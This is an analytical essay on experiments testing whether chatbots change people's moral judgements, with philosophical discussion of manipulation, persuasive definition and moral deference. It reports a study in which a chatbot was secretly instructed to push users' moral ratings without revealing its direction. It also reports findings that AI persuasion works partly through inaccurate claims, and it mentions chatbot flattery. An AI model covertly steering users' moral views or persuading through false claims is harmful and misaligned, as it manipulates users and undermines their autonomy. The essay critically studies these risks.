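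Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice one recommendation at a time. They think people briefly check each piece of advice for obvious problems and, if they find none, follow it to some extent. Absurd reasons fail this check. The researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people in the opposite direction from the advice, so that result needs to be replicated. The evidence is clearer that absurd reasons made the advice less persuasive than no reasons.

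However, the case for deference is weaker than it looks. A study of this size could easily have missed an advantage of about three points for good reasons. Also, anyone who reads that the laptop would fetch $300 online can see why its owner might want to sell it there. Participants who received no reasons may have thought of this one themselves, and the "good" reasons added little to it. A stronger test would use a reason that participants were unlikely to think of on their own.

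### Chatbots built on rival moral principles

A single piece of advice might change someone's answer about a laptop without changing how they think about other cases. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots with a consistent moral outlook could have a broader effect. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and duties (deontology) and one that argued as a utilitarian would.

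The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and gave a verdict after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

*Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes the crying baby dilemma, which is often used in this research. Townspeople are hiding from soldiers who will murder them if a baby cries, and the question is whether it is appropriate to smother the baby. Someone who says no may be strongly averse to causing harm or may give little weight to saving the other people, and a single answer can't show which.

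Researchers separate concern for outcomes from aversion to causing harm with a method called process dissociation, which comes from memory research, according to *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*. They add an easier version of each dilemma. In the easier crying baby dilemma, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour. Both motives then favour sparing the baby, whereas they conflict in the hard version.

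The method assumes that a concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, an aversion to causing harm decides the answer with probability D. If neither decides it, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

P(refuse harm, easy version) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(refuse harm, hard version) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U, and U then gives D:

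U = P(refuse harm, easy version) − P(refuse harm, hard version)

D = P(refuse harm, hard version) / (1 − U)

Suppose Tom refuses to cause harm in 8 of 10 easy versions and 6 of 10 hard ones. His U is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and his D is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The table shows two ways his answers might change.

| Tom's answers | Refuses, easy versions | Refuses, hard versions | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
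| After the duty-based chatbot | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| After the utilitarian chatbot | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In the second row, Tom has become more reluctant to cause harm whatever the outcome, so only D rises. In the third, the outcome makes much more difference to his answers, so only U rises. (Someone who refused in every easy version and never in a hard one would have a U of 1, and calculating D would mean dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five such people across their two experiments.)

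The real participants changed in much the same way as Tom. These are their average scores, standardised so that 0 is roughly the average across the whole experiment:

| Chatbot and score | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based, D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based, U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian, D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian, U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

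Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles and did not significantly change the other. Answering the dilemmas repeatedly can't explain this, because both groups did so and their scores changed in different ways. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group who never talked to a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who used the utilitarian chatbot had a higher U, and people who used the duty-based one had a higher D and a lower U.

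After two weeks, about 70% of the rise in D and 80% of the rise in U remained. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments. But participants were judging dilemmas they had already discussed, and could have remembered their conclusions. Testing them on new dilemmas would show whether their way of thinking had changed.

No one had argued the other side in the meantime, either. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, robot advisers influenced people as much as human advisers did, but people often moved back towards their first preference after hearing a different view.

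Even a lasting rise in U doesn't show that someone has become a utilitarian. *Social class and moral judgment* recommends treating the two scores as tendencies to maximise good outcomes and to reject harm, because people's answers can be consistent with a principle they don't hold. The scores also don't measure whether people think the dilemmas have objective answers, since an objectivist and a relativist could give the same 20 verdicts.

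In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues also asked participants about 11 policies, including legalising assisted dying. The duty-based chatbot had raised D, and people with a higher D tended to support legalisation less. Multiplying the chatbot's effect on D by the link between D and support gives an estimated fall in support of 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about half a point. The link between D and support is a correlation, so the chatbot may not have caused the fall.

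If it did, it changed people's views on assisted dying without discussing the policy. A user influenced this way would have no reason to feel corrected, because the chatbot never said their view on assisted dying was wrong.

### Five-minute conversations about wrongdoing

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make stronger claims about lasting influence in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, who rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who is bad at the job. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and four were about harmless topics such as whether dogs are better than cats. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight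 acts once more.

In the moral conversations, the chatbot secretly tried to change the participant's rating. It was instructed to raise considerations through questions and comparisons, and never to reveal which way it was pushing. It argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random.

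| Conversation | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed, and Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and even strengthened. But except when a rating was exactly 5, the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and high and low ratings tend to drift there anyway.

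This drift is called regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that the children of very tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. Extreme measurements are often extreme partly by chance, and the chance part is unlikely to recur. Participants had 13 seconds to give their first rating, so someone who gave the manager a 9 might well have given a 7 on another day. Dividing people at a cut-off score, as Teng and colleagues did at 5, can be enough to produce the effect, according to *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies*.

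By a rough calculation, regression to the mean could explain much of the change in ratings. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) reports that when people judged the same dilemmas twice, about a week apart, nearly half the ratings changed, and the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. The Hong Kong participants' first ratings averaged about 6. If their ratings were equally stable, the high ratings would fall from 7.48 to about 7.0 without any persuasion, and the low ones would rise from 3.19 to about 4.1. That would account for roughly three-quarters of the fall and two-thirds of the rise after two weeks. The real shares could be quite different, because the two studies used different dilemmas, people and intervals.

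The harmless conversations don't solve the problem if we look only at the average change in ratings, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones cancel out. The study's main measure of persuasion has a related fault. Suppose one rating goes from 3 to 4 and another from 7 to 6. After moral conversations, both changes count as successful persuasion, so the score averages 0.24. After harmless conversations, the fall counts as negative, so the same ratings average only 0.10.

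Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by also splitting the ratings from the harmless conversations into high and low groups at 5. Neither group changed significantly immediately afterwards, while the ratings from the moral conversations did, so regression to the mean does not fully explain the immediate effect.

But the check undermines the claim that the effect strengthened. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings from the harmless conversations fell, while those from the conversations about leniency stayed about the same. The researchers see this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. However, if the chatbot had lowered the leniency ratings, the later fall in the other ratings narrowed the gap between them, so the effect had probably weakened, though some of it may have remained.

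It is also unclear how much of the immediate effect was persuasion. Participants in the moral conversations spent five minutes thinking about the act, while the others talked about something else. Thinking about the manager that long might lead someone to abandon a hasty rating of 9 even if the chatbot hadn't argued for leniency. The researchers could have separated these explanations by randomizing the direction of the chatbot's argument for every act.

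The researchers' claim that participants didn't notice the persuasion is even weaker. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likable and convincing, but the researchers did not report asking participants whether either one had tried to change their minds. Similar impressions of the chatbots don't show that the persuasion went unnoticed, because a person can find one chatbot convincing about dogs and another convincing while knowing that it is trying to persuade them.

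### How much of the persuasion is factual

An argument about assisted dying can include many factual claims, such as claims about what happened in places that legalised it. If a user changes their mind mainly because of those claims, they may have been corrected about the facts, as Maya was about pigs.

The largest relevant study is about politics rather than morality. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Of the eight strategies they tested, the most successful was telling the model to provide facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, was less persuasive than that basic instruction.

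The number of checkable factual claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between the study's conditions. It explained 75% among models whose developers had done the final training, as with commercial chatbots. Versions of the AI that made more factual claims tended to persuade people more, but these percentages don't measure how much facts contributed to each person's change of mind.

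Later experiments tested this more directly by slowing the AI down. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters on UK policy issues and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants also felt they had learned less from the slower version.

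But people's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of false claims was also almost unrelated to whether people thought the other side had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Someone could therefore feel corrected about the facts of assisted dying after reading several false claims.

The effect of the AI conversations also faded, falling from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

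Factual claims can't explain the laptop results in the same way. People already knew the two prices and the promise from the dilemma, and they moved towards the selfish option even when the advice was only a recommendation. The laptop case is therefore closer to a disagreement about what matters, like Leo's view of pigs. Most of the political issues presumably involve both facts and values, so studies of political persuasion can't show how much influence a purely moral argument would have.

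### Whether people thought they had been mistaken

None of these studies measured whether participants thought they had been mistaken or how objective they considered the moral questions. A participant who moved the laptop slider from 30 to 20 might have decided that their first answer was wrong, grown less confident in it, or felt that an adviser had given them permission to take the money.

In their third study, Landes and colleagues asked participants whether AdviceAI's reasons had made them rethink their answer, which is the closest available measure of correction. Participants reported more rethinking after good reasons than after none, although their answers had not changed significantly more. But people can rethink an answer and decide that it was right, or change it without deciding that the first one was a mistake, so neither measure shows whether they felt corrected.

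Participants in that study also tended to say they would have given the same answer whatever AdviceAI had recommended. An earlier experiment suggests that people are poor judges of this. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of participants said they had not been influenced by a statement arguing for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Yet the answers they believed they would have given without reading the statement tended to match its position. People can't experience advice as a correction if they don't notice that it changed their view.

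### An experiment on the experience of correction

To find out whether objectivists experience a chatbot's disagreement as a correction, researchers would need to measure how objective participants think each claim is before the chatbot says anything. In a first session, participants could rate how much they agree with about 30 claims and how certain they are about each. Some claims would be moral, such as that assisted dying is permissible. Others would be factual, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, or matters of taste, such as that bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate.

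Participants would also complete measures of truth-aptness and disagreement for each claim, with a follow-up question about people from different cultures to identify cultural relativists. They would then rate how impartial they think chatbots are, before any chatbot's verdict could influence the rating.

A week later, the same people would discuss some of the claims with a chatbot. The researchers would choose claims that each participant leaned towards or against without being certain, because Goodwin and Darley's first two experiments left such claims out. The researchers would randomly assign the chatbot to argue for the claim, argue against it or discuss it without taking a side, regardless of what the participant had said in the first session. They would also randomly assign how it worded its arguments: as a flat verdict, a verdict with a reason, a view attributed to ethicists or other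 suitable experts, or a question.

Contradicting people pushes them towards the middle of the scale, the same direction as regression to the mean, so some of their movement would be regression. But people with the same first rating who heard support or a neutral discussion would regress too, so any difference between the groups would be due to the chatbot's argument.

After rating the claim again, participants would describe in their own words what had happened, so that the researchers' options didn't put ideas in their heads. They would then choose the closest description:

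- I found out that I had been mistaken.
- The chatbot talked me round, but my earlier view wasn't a mistake.
- I had no real view before, and now I have one.
- I haven't changed my mind.

Anyone who chose the first option would then say whether they had been mistaken about a fact, what most people think, how their own beliefs fit together, or the moral question itself. Without this follow-up, Maya, who learned about pigs, and Rosa, who noticed a conflict between her beliefs, would look the same as someone who thought they had discovered an objective moral truth.

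The factual and taste claims would test whether the descriptions distinguish corrected mistakes from changed preferences. People who learn that the capital is Canberra should mostly say that they had been mistaken, and people who come to prefer bitter chocolate should mostly not. If the two groups gave similar answers, the moral results would mean little. The chatbot would have to argue for the wrong answer on some factual claims to show whether false corrections feel the same as true ones. The researchers would need to tell participants the truth afterwards.

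If seeing a moral claim as objective makes disagreement about it feel like correction, the same person should report discovering they were wrong more often about moral claims they had called objective than about those they had called matters of opinion. That difference should remain after researchers control for how certain the person was and how far their rating moved.

The researchers' results would depend on whether they counted everyone the chatbot contradicted or only those who changed their minds. Suppose the chatbot contradicts 200 objectivists and 200 relativists about assisted dying. Forty objectivists and 80 relativists change their minds, and 24 of those in each group say they had been mistaken. Among people who change their minds, objectivists feel corrected twice as often (60% against 30%). Among everyone the chatbot contradicts, the share is 12% in both groups, because fewer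 objectivists change their minds. Both comparisons are worth reporting, since the first describes what changing one's mind is like and the second describes how often a contradiction feels like a correction.

The study would have to be large. If the true figures among people who changed their minds were 60% and 45%, the study would need about 170 such people in each group to detect the difference reliably. If one contradiction in five changed someone's mind, that would require about 1,700 contradictions in total, and more if each participant supplied several.

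Even then, the result would be a correlation, because the researchers would have measured people's objectivism without changing it. They could try to change it by asking some participants to argue with the chatbot to win and others to argue to learn, as Fisher and colleagues did. But trying to win may also make people less willing to admit a mistake, so the researchers would need to check how these participants responded to the factual claims too. If people who argued to win were also slower to admit they had been wrong about Canberra, the instruction would have changed more than their objectivism.

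## Whether the experience of correction legitimates the influence or disguises it

Suppose that experiment found that many objectivists feel corrected when a chatbot changes their minds. A defender of the chatbot could cite the result as evidence that these users saw the exchange as a matter of getting something right, while a critic could reply that they may have mistaken a moral stance for information. Both agree about what the users felt but disagree about what makes influence acceptable.

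### Being addressed by one's own standards

The defence works best for someone like Rosa, whose reason for letting patients refuse treatment counts against her own opposition to assisted dying. Suppose a chatbot points this out, and she gives up her opposition. The defender can argue as follows:

1. Rosa treats her belief about assisted dying as one that reasons could show to be mistaken.
2. The chatbot offers her such a reason.
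3. She changes her mind because the reason is good by standards she already accepts.
4. Influence that works through a person's own assessment of reasons is legitimate.
5. The chatbot's influence on Rosa is therefore legitimate.

Rosa's feeling that she was mistaken supports this argument because it suggests that she judged her old belief wrong by her own standards. If the chatbot had merely worn her down, she would be less likely to say she had been mistaken.

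The argument holds even if the chatbot is wrong about assisted dying. A conscientious teacher who gives pupils the best available reasons for a theory does not wrong them if the theory later turns out to be false. But legitimate influence can therefore leave Rosa with a false belief, however strongly she feels corrected.

Her feeling of being corrected is also weak evidence that the reasons changed her mind. In the laptop experiments, Landes and colleagues found that people shifted their views about as much after a recommendation without reasons as after one with good reasons. Someone could feel corrected after a recommendation that gave no reasons to assess, and the second step of the argument would then be false.

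A longer conversation can also change the standards by which a person judges herself wrong. Suppose Rosa first thinks that both a patient's wishes and protecting life matter. The chatbot spends half an hour persuading her that only wishes matter, then shows her that this conflicts with her view of assisted dying. She can truthfully say that she was wrong by her own standards, but she has held one of them for only a few minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists a more direct version among its examples of manipulation, in which someone makes another person doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice.

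The defender can't simply require that people's standards stay fixed, because moral learning changes them. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) compares learning to recognise unfairness with learning to read X-rays. Beginners have to see many X-rays before they can tell which white blotches indicate disease, and they do well to ask a more experienced colleague about difficult cases. They end up judging by standards they learned from someone else, and nobody thinks they have been tricked.

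Rosa's case is more like the beginner's if the chatbot gave her reasons for the new standard and she would still accept it after hearing someone defend the old one. Her opinion a week later, after talking to people who disagree with the chatbot, would be better evidence of this than how she feels when the conversation ends.

### News of a fact or a change of attitude

The critic argues that people scrutinise advocacy more than news. Someone who opens the door to a campaigner for assisted dying may wonder what the campaigner is leaving out, but when the radio reports that a bridge has closed, they just take another road. A chatbot's "Assisted dying is permissible" sounds like the radio report, but it may make the user more favourable to assisted dying, as the campaigner hoped to do. A user who hears it as news could therefore change their attitude without scrutinising the claim as they would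 the campaigner's.

As it stands, the argument that factual wording disguises a chatbot's moral influence depends too much on grammar. If objectivism is true, the chatbot is making a factual claim, so factual wording disguises nothing. If expressivism is true, the chatbot's sentence expresses an attitude, but so does a campaigner's identically worded "Assisted dying is permissible". People routinely dispute moral claims even though these claims are worded as statements of fact.

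A better version of the complaint is that users may think a chatbot's moral claims are better established than they are. Someone who has been getting correct answers about train times and tax forms may trust an answer about assisted dying just as much. This version doesn't depend on a particular view of morality, because objectivists and expressivists can both object to presenting a disputed claim as settled. It does depend on how users respond, and no study seems to have tested whether they examine a chatbot's moral claims less carefully than a campaigner's. The participants who rejected advice about sentient laptops were paying some attention, but advice that absurd takes little scrutiny to reject.

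Stevenson described a way of changing attitudes that is harder to notice, which he called persuasive definition in a 1938 paper quoted in CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*. The speaker takes a word that, like "old maid", both describes and judges, and changes what it describes while keeping its emotional force. This produces "a redirection of people's attitudes".

Suppose Ben asks a chatbot whether it would be compassionate to help his mother to die. The chatbot could reply that real compassion means letting people decide how their suffering ends, or that it means staying with people to the end and never cutting their lives short. Either reply would sound like an explanation of a word, and Ben might feel that he had misunderstood what compassion was. But he couldn't use a dictionary to check which reply is right, because each one builds a position on assisted dying into the definition.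 Stevenson thought people could use persuasive definitions unconsciously, so the chatbot could steer Ben without intending to.

Some persuasive definitions are defensible, although Aberdein (1998), in *Persuasive Definition*, describes Stevenson's term as a name for "a suspect form of moral argument". Many legal systems used to define rape so that it excluded a husband's rape of his wife. Campaigners who changed the definition kept the word's condemnation and extended it to acts the law had ignored. They also argued openly that a wife's consent matters as much as anyone else's. Ben can ask the chatbot to be equally open by describing the choice without the word "compassion" and then giving its reasons.

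A company can avoid choosing its chatbot's words because of their slant, even though, as a defender might say, some slant is unavoidable in any wording. People also call slant unavoidable for surgeons, who must describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, although patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this argument with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a packed underground train. Jones can't help bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

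### Which accounts of manipulation need a moral truth

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. If they are right, disguised persuasion is manipulation, but a chatbot that announced which side it was arguing for, and how, would not be manipulating anyone.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects this definition, partly because of an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel extremely guilty. She cancels the trip. Mike is manipulating her even if she can see exactly what he is doing, so telling users about an influence may not be enough to make it acceptable.

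Other accounts focus on the state the influence leaves someone in, or on how the influencer chose the method. They differ in whether we need to know the moral truth before we can call an influence manipulative:

| Account | What makes influence manipulative | Does it need a moral truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Noggle | The influencer tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the influencer thinks is ideal for them | No |
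| Barnhill | The influence makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically against their own interests | Only if the ideals are objective and the supposed fault is a false moral belief or an attitude that depends on one |
| Klenk | The influencer disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have | No |

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares manipulation to lying. People lie when they say what they believe is false, even if it happens to be true. Similarly, they manipulate when they try to lead someone away from what they themselves think that person should believe, want or feel. Someone who vividly describes starving children to make a listener as sad as the speaker thinks appropriate is therefore not being manipulative. Neither is a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears, because he thinks the fears are justified. Noggle adds that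 the sincere racist may be worse than someone who only pretends to hold racist views. An influence can therefore be seriously wrong without being manipulative.

Barnhill thinks people use "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes judging by the influencer's ideals and sometimes by objective ones. The philosopher Jason Hanna favours the objective standard. Under it, if the chatbot's only possible fault was giving Ben a false moral belief, we would have to know whether assisted dying is permissible before calling the influence manipulative. We would not need to know this if the chatbot had persuaded him with a false claim about what happens to patients, because that claim would be false whether or not assisted dying is permissible.

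In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk holds that someone can manipulate people into believing the truth. Klenk's example is a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about winning their votes. The voters end up with a reasonable belief, but Klenk thinks the politician has manipulated them, because the politician would have used another method if it had worked better.

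Landes and colleagues look at influence from the listener's side. If a reason convinces people by their own standards, they argue, it doesn't matter that its source is indifferent to the truth. Klenk could agree that the voters were right to be convinced and still blame the politician. Likewise, a user can be right to change their mind even if the company behind the chatbot was wrong to persuade them the way it did. The feeling of being corrected is at best evidence that the user was right to change their mind, not evidence of why the company chose its method.

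It is unclear whether chatbots have aims, or any view of what users ought to feel. Klenk allows that we could treat a digital technology either as an agent that manipulates or as a tool that someone else uses to manipulate. If the chatbot is a tool, we can apply these accounts to the company. Suppose a company sincerely believes that assisted dying is permissible, tests twenty honest ways of saying so, and keeps the one that changes the most minds. On Klenk's account, the company is manipulating users, because it chose the wording without caring whether the wording revealed any reasons. On Noggle's account, it isn't, as long as it is trying to bring users' beliefs and feelings closer to what it thinks they should be.

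### When opposite messages both persuade

The critic can also draw on experiments with AI advice. In Lyu and colleagues' study, duty-based and utilitarian chatbots each moved people towards the chatbot's principles, and in Landes and colleagues' study, selfish and altruistic advice each moved answers in the direction advised. Suppose two chatbots give opposite verdicts on the same act, and each persuades some users, who say they have discovered a mistake. If the question has one right answer, at most one chatbot has corrected anybody. Both groups report the same experience, so we can't use it to identify which chatbot, if either, was right.

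How much the feeling can tell us depends on how often it accompanies true and false verdicts. Bayes' theorem gives:

odds that the verdict is true, given the feeling = odds beforehand × P(feeling, given a true verdict) / P(feeling, given a false verdict)

For example, imagine that 100 users hear a true verdict and another 100 hear a false one. If 60 in each group feel corrected, half of those who feel corrected have heard the truth, the same share as among all 200 users, so the feeling is no evidence that the verdict is true. If 60 feel corrected after the true verdict but only 30 after the false one, two-thirds of those who feel corrected (60 of 90) have heard the truth, so the feeling is some evidence for the verdict. If the feeling were more common after false verdicts, it would be evidence against the verdict.

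Nobody has measured these rates for moral claims. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, participants who read altruistic advice rated its quality at 79 out of 100 on average, while those who read selfish advice rated it at 39, but both kinds of advice influenced people's answers. People might also feel corrected less often after selfish advice. Even then, that feeling might follow what they have learned to praise, which may or may not be what is right.

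The argument is weaker when chatbots defend general principles rather than give opposite verdicts on one act. If consequences and duties both matter, a utilitarian chatbot could correct someone who ignores consequences, and a duty-based chatbot could correct someone who takes promises lightly. The argument also assumes that the right answer is the same for every user. A subjectivist could say each chatbot corrected a different person by that person's own standards. Objectivists can't say this about opposite verdicts on the same act, so the argument should worry them most.

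The defender can reply that false factual claims also persuade people and can leave them feeling well informed, as Hackenburg and colleagues' debates suggest. A user told that the capital of Australia is Melbourne might feel corrected, but we would not conclude from this that nobody can be corrected about geography.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that opposite effects make moral correction impossible. But it doesn't make the feeling of correction any more reliable, and it suggests that we shouldn't rely on that feeling for factual claims either. People can find out whether they were right about Canberra by checking an atlas.

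Moral claims can't be looked up in an atlas, but some factual claims are hard to check too. Sliwa imagines someone who has bought a painting that may be a real Monet, but distinguished experts disagree about whether it is. The owner can't settle the matter by trusting whichever expert they happen to ask. Sliwa concludes that the problem with trusting someone's word in such cases is controversy, which can affect both factual and moral questions.

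The disputes still differ in how they could end. The art experts might agree in advance that a pigment first made after Monet's death would prove the painting a fake. People who disagree about assisted dying may have no such test. They could agree about the facts and still disagree about what to do, like the union and the company in Stevenson's example of a wage dispute, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*.

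People can check some parts of a moral view. They can look up the facts it relies on, as Maya did with pigs, or look for conflicts between their beliefs, as Rosa could have done. They can also ask whether they would accept the same treatment themselves. Two well-informed and consistent people may still disagree after these checks. An objectivist can say that one of them is wrong anyway, since a fact can exist even if nobody can discover it. Julius Caesar either sneezed on the day he crossed the Rubicon or he didn't. But if a chatbot said that he had, it would be unreasonable to feel corrected, even if the chatbot happened to be right.

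### Taking a moral claim on trust

When people can't check a claim, they often rely on someone who seems to know. Alison Hills is one of the best-known critics of doing this with moral claims. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) focuses on "pure" moral testimony, which is a moral claim made without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". She doesn't object to relying on a friend about whether animals can suffer, or to taking moral advice that you assess for yourself. The puzzle is why accepting the bare moral claim seems odd if it could give you knowledge.

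Hills thinks that people need moral understanding as well as knowledge. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons for it, and do the same in similar cases. People can't usually acquire these abilities by being told that eating meat is wrong.

Hills also thinks that understanding affects the moral worth of actions. Suppose a shopkeeper gives customers the right change only because someone told her that this was right. According to Hills, the shopkeeper does the right thing, but her action lacks moral worth because she isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. A user who gave up meat because a chatbot said, without explanation, that eating it was wrong would be in the same position. If they felt corrected, they might not notice that they couldn't explain why they had been wrong.

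Sliwa thinks moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning their wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier parents to pay more than Sara's. They worry that their own interest in the money is affecting their judgement, so they ask a friend. Hills might want them to treat the friend's answer as a starting point for their own thinking. Sliwa replies that more thinking could be a mistake, because it gives them another chance to talk themselves into the answer that suits them.

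Sliwa gives other explanations for the cases that seem wrong. In one case, Sam phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. It is disturbing that Sam doesn't already know the answer, but since he doesn't, he is right to ask. Sometimes the trouble is the motive for asking, as when someone consults her mother about every hard decision so that she can blame her mother if it goes badly.

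Eleanor, who decides that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so, makes a different mistake. Thoughtful people disagree about the question, so if she had asked another equally trustworthy friend, she might have formed the opposite belief. The same is true of a user who asks a single chatbot about assisted dying. Sliwa's defence of moral testimony therefore doesn't support accepting a chatbot's verdict on that question without reasons.

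Hills grants that these explanations account for part of the unease, but doubts that they account for all of it. People who refuse to defer often feel it is important to think the matter through themselves. Worries about controversy can't easily explain this, because those worries apply just as much to a person's own judgement.

The objectivist David Enoch goes further than Sliwa. In *Moral Deference*, he argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. For example, if Priya is right about a kind of case 60% of the time, and an adviser is right 80% of the time, deferring would halve her risk of error, from 40% to 20%. If other people would suffer for her mistakes, it would be hard to justify insisting on her own judgement. But the argument applies only if the adviser is more reliable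 than she is, and Priya has no easy way to establish that a chatbot is.

That difficulty may explain why moral deference seems suspicious. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that it seems suspicious for the same reason that deferring to a peer does, someone no better placed than you to know the answer. If so, users might become less uneasy about deferring to chatbots as they came to see them as better moral judges than themselves, whether or not they had good evidence for it.

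The two sides are closer than they appear. Hills accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and then do it. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, also criticises moral deference but allows that it may almost always be the right choice when people can't learn the answer another way without major drawbacks. Deferring can still be worse than reaching the same knowledge without it. As Hills describes Howell's view, someone who learns from testimony that they should give to the needy may not feel moved to give, or see how the belief fits with their other moral beliefs.

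A simple relativist can easily explain the unease about moral deference, because if moral truth is relative to each person, there seems to be little reason to trust anyone else's moral judgement. Objectivists need another explanation, and Hills points out that sophisticated subjectivists and quasi-realists do too. They want to talk of moral truth and knowledge, so they have to explain why people shouldn't get that knowledge from others.

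### Conditions that both sides could accept

Both the defender and the critic have grounds to want a chatbot to state the reasons for its moral claims. Without those reasons, the user would have nothing to assess, and the defender's argument would fail. Stating them also helps the critic, because a user who can see an argument can look for what it leaves out. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from testimony when it is cooperative and not merely deferential. This suggests that Rosa could learn more by working through the conflict in her beliefs with a chatbot than by reading its conclusion.

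But reasons can be visible without having changed anyone's mind, as the laptop experiments suggest. A chatbot can also mislead with true and relevant reasons if they all support one side. A user could guard against both problems by trying to explain the argument in their own words and then asking the chatbot for the best case against it.

The critic will also want the chatbot to say when thoughtful people disagree. Sliwa's view supports this too, because a user can't tell whether it is safe to rely on one adviser without knowing how controversial the question is. The chatbot wouldn't have to invent a debate about slavery. The defender might worry that mentioning disagreement about assisted dying will make users think there is no right answer, and Beebe's results suggest it might. The chatbot could reduce that risk by saying that people disagree about what the right answer is, which doesn't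 imply that every answer is equally good.

Users also need to be able to contest what the chatbot says. Noggle observes that someone who offers sincere advice can still be pushy, or fail to respect the other person's right to reject it. Stevenson thought that a disagreement in attitude could be an exchange in which each person influenced the other and both benefited. A chatbot offers something like this only if a good objection can change its answer. It shouldn't give way merely because the user is annoyed, or the user will learn nothing from objecting. Cheng and colleagues' work on flattery suggests that giving way like this is a real danger.

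The critic could reasonably add that users should know if someone has decided in advance which way the chatbot will argue. Teng and colleagues' chatbot, for example, had instructions to hide which way it was pushing users. A user who knew about such an instruction could ask for the other side. The defender has no good reason to object, because if the chatbot influences users through their own assessment of reasons, that influence should persist after they learn about it.

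These conditions would not satisfy everyone. Suppose a dying man has asked a nurse to keep something secret, and she has ten minutes to decide whether to tell his daughter. With no time to weigh the arguments, she asks a chatbot. Sliwa and Enoch could approve of her following its advice if she had good reason to think it more reliable than she was about such cases. Hills could accept that too, but would think it better if the nurse later worked out why the advice was right. A critic who regards every unexplained moral verdict as disguised advocacy would still object, but would have to say what the nurse should have done instead.
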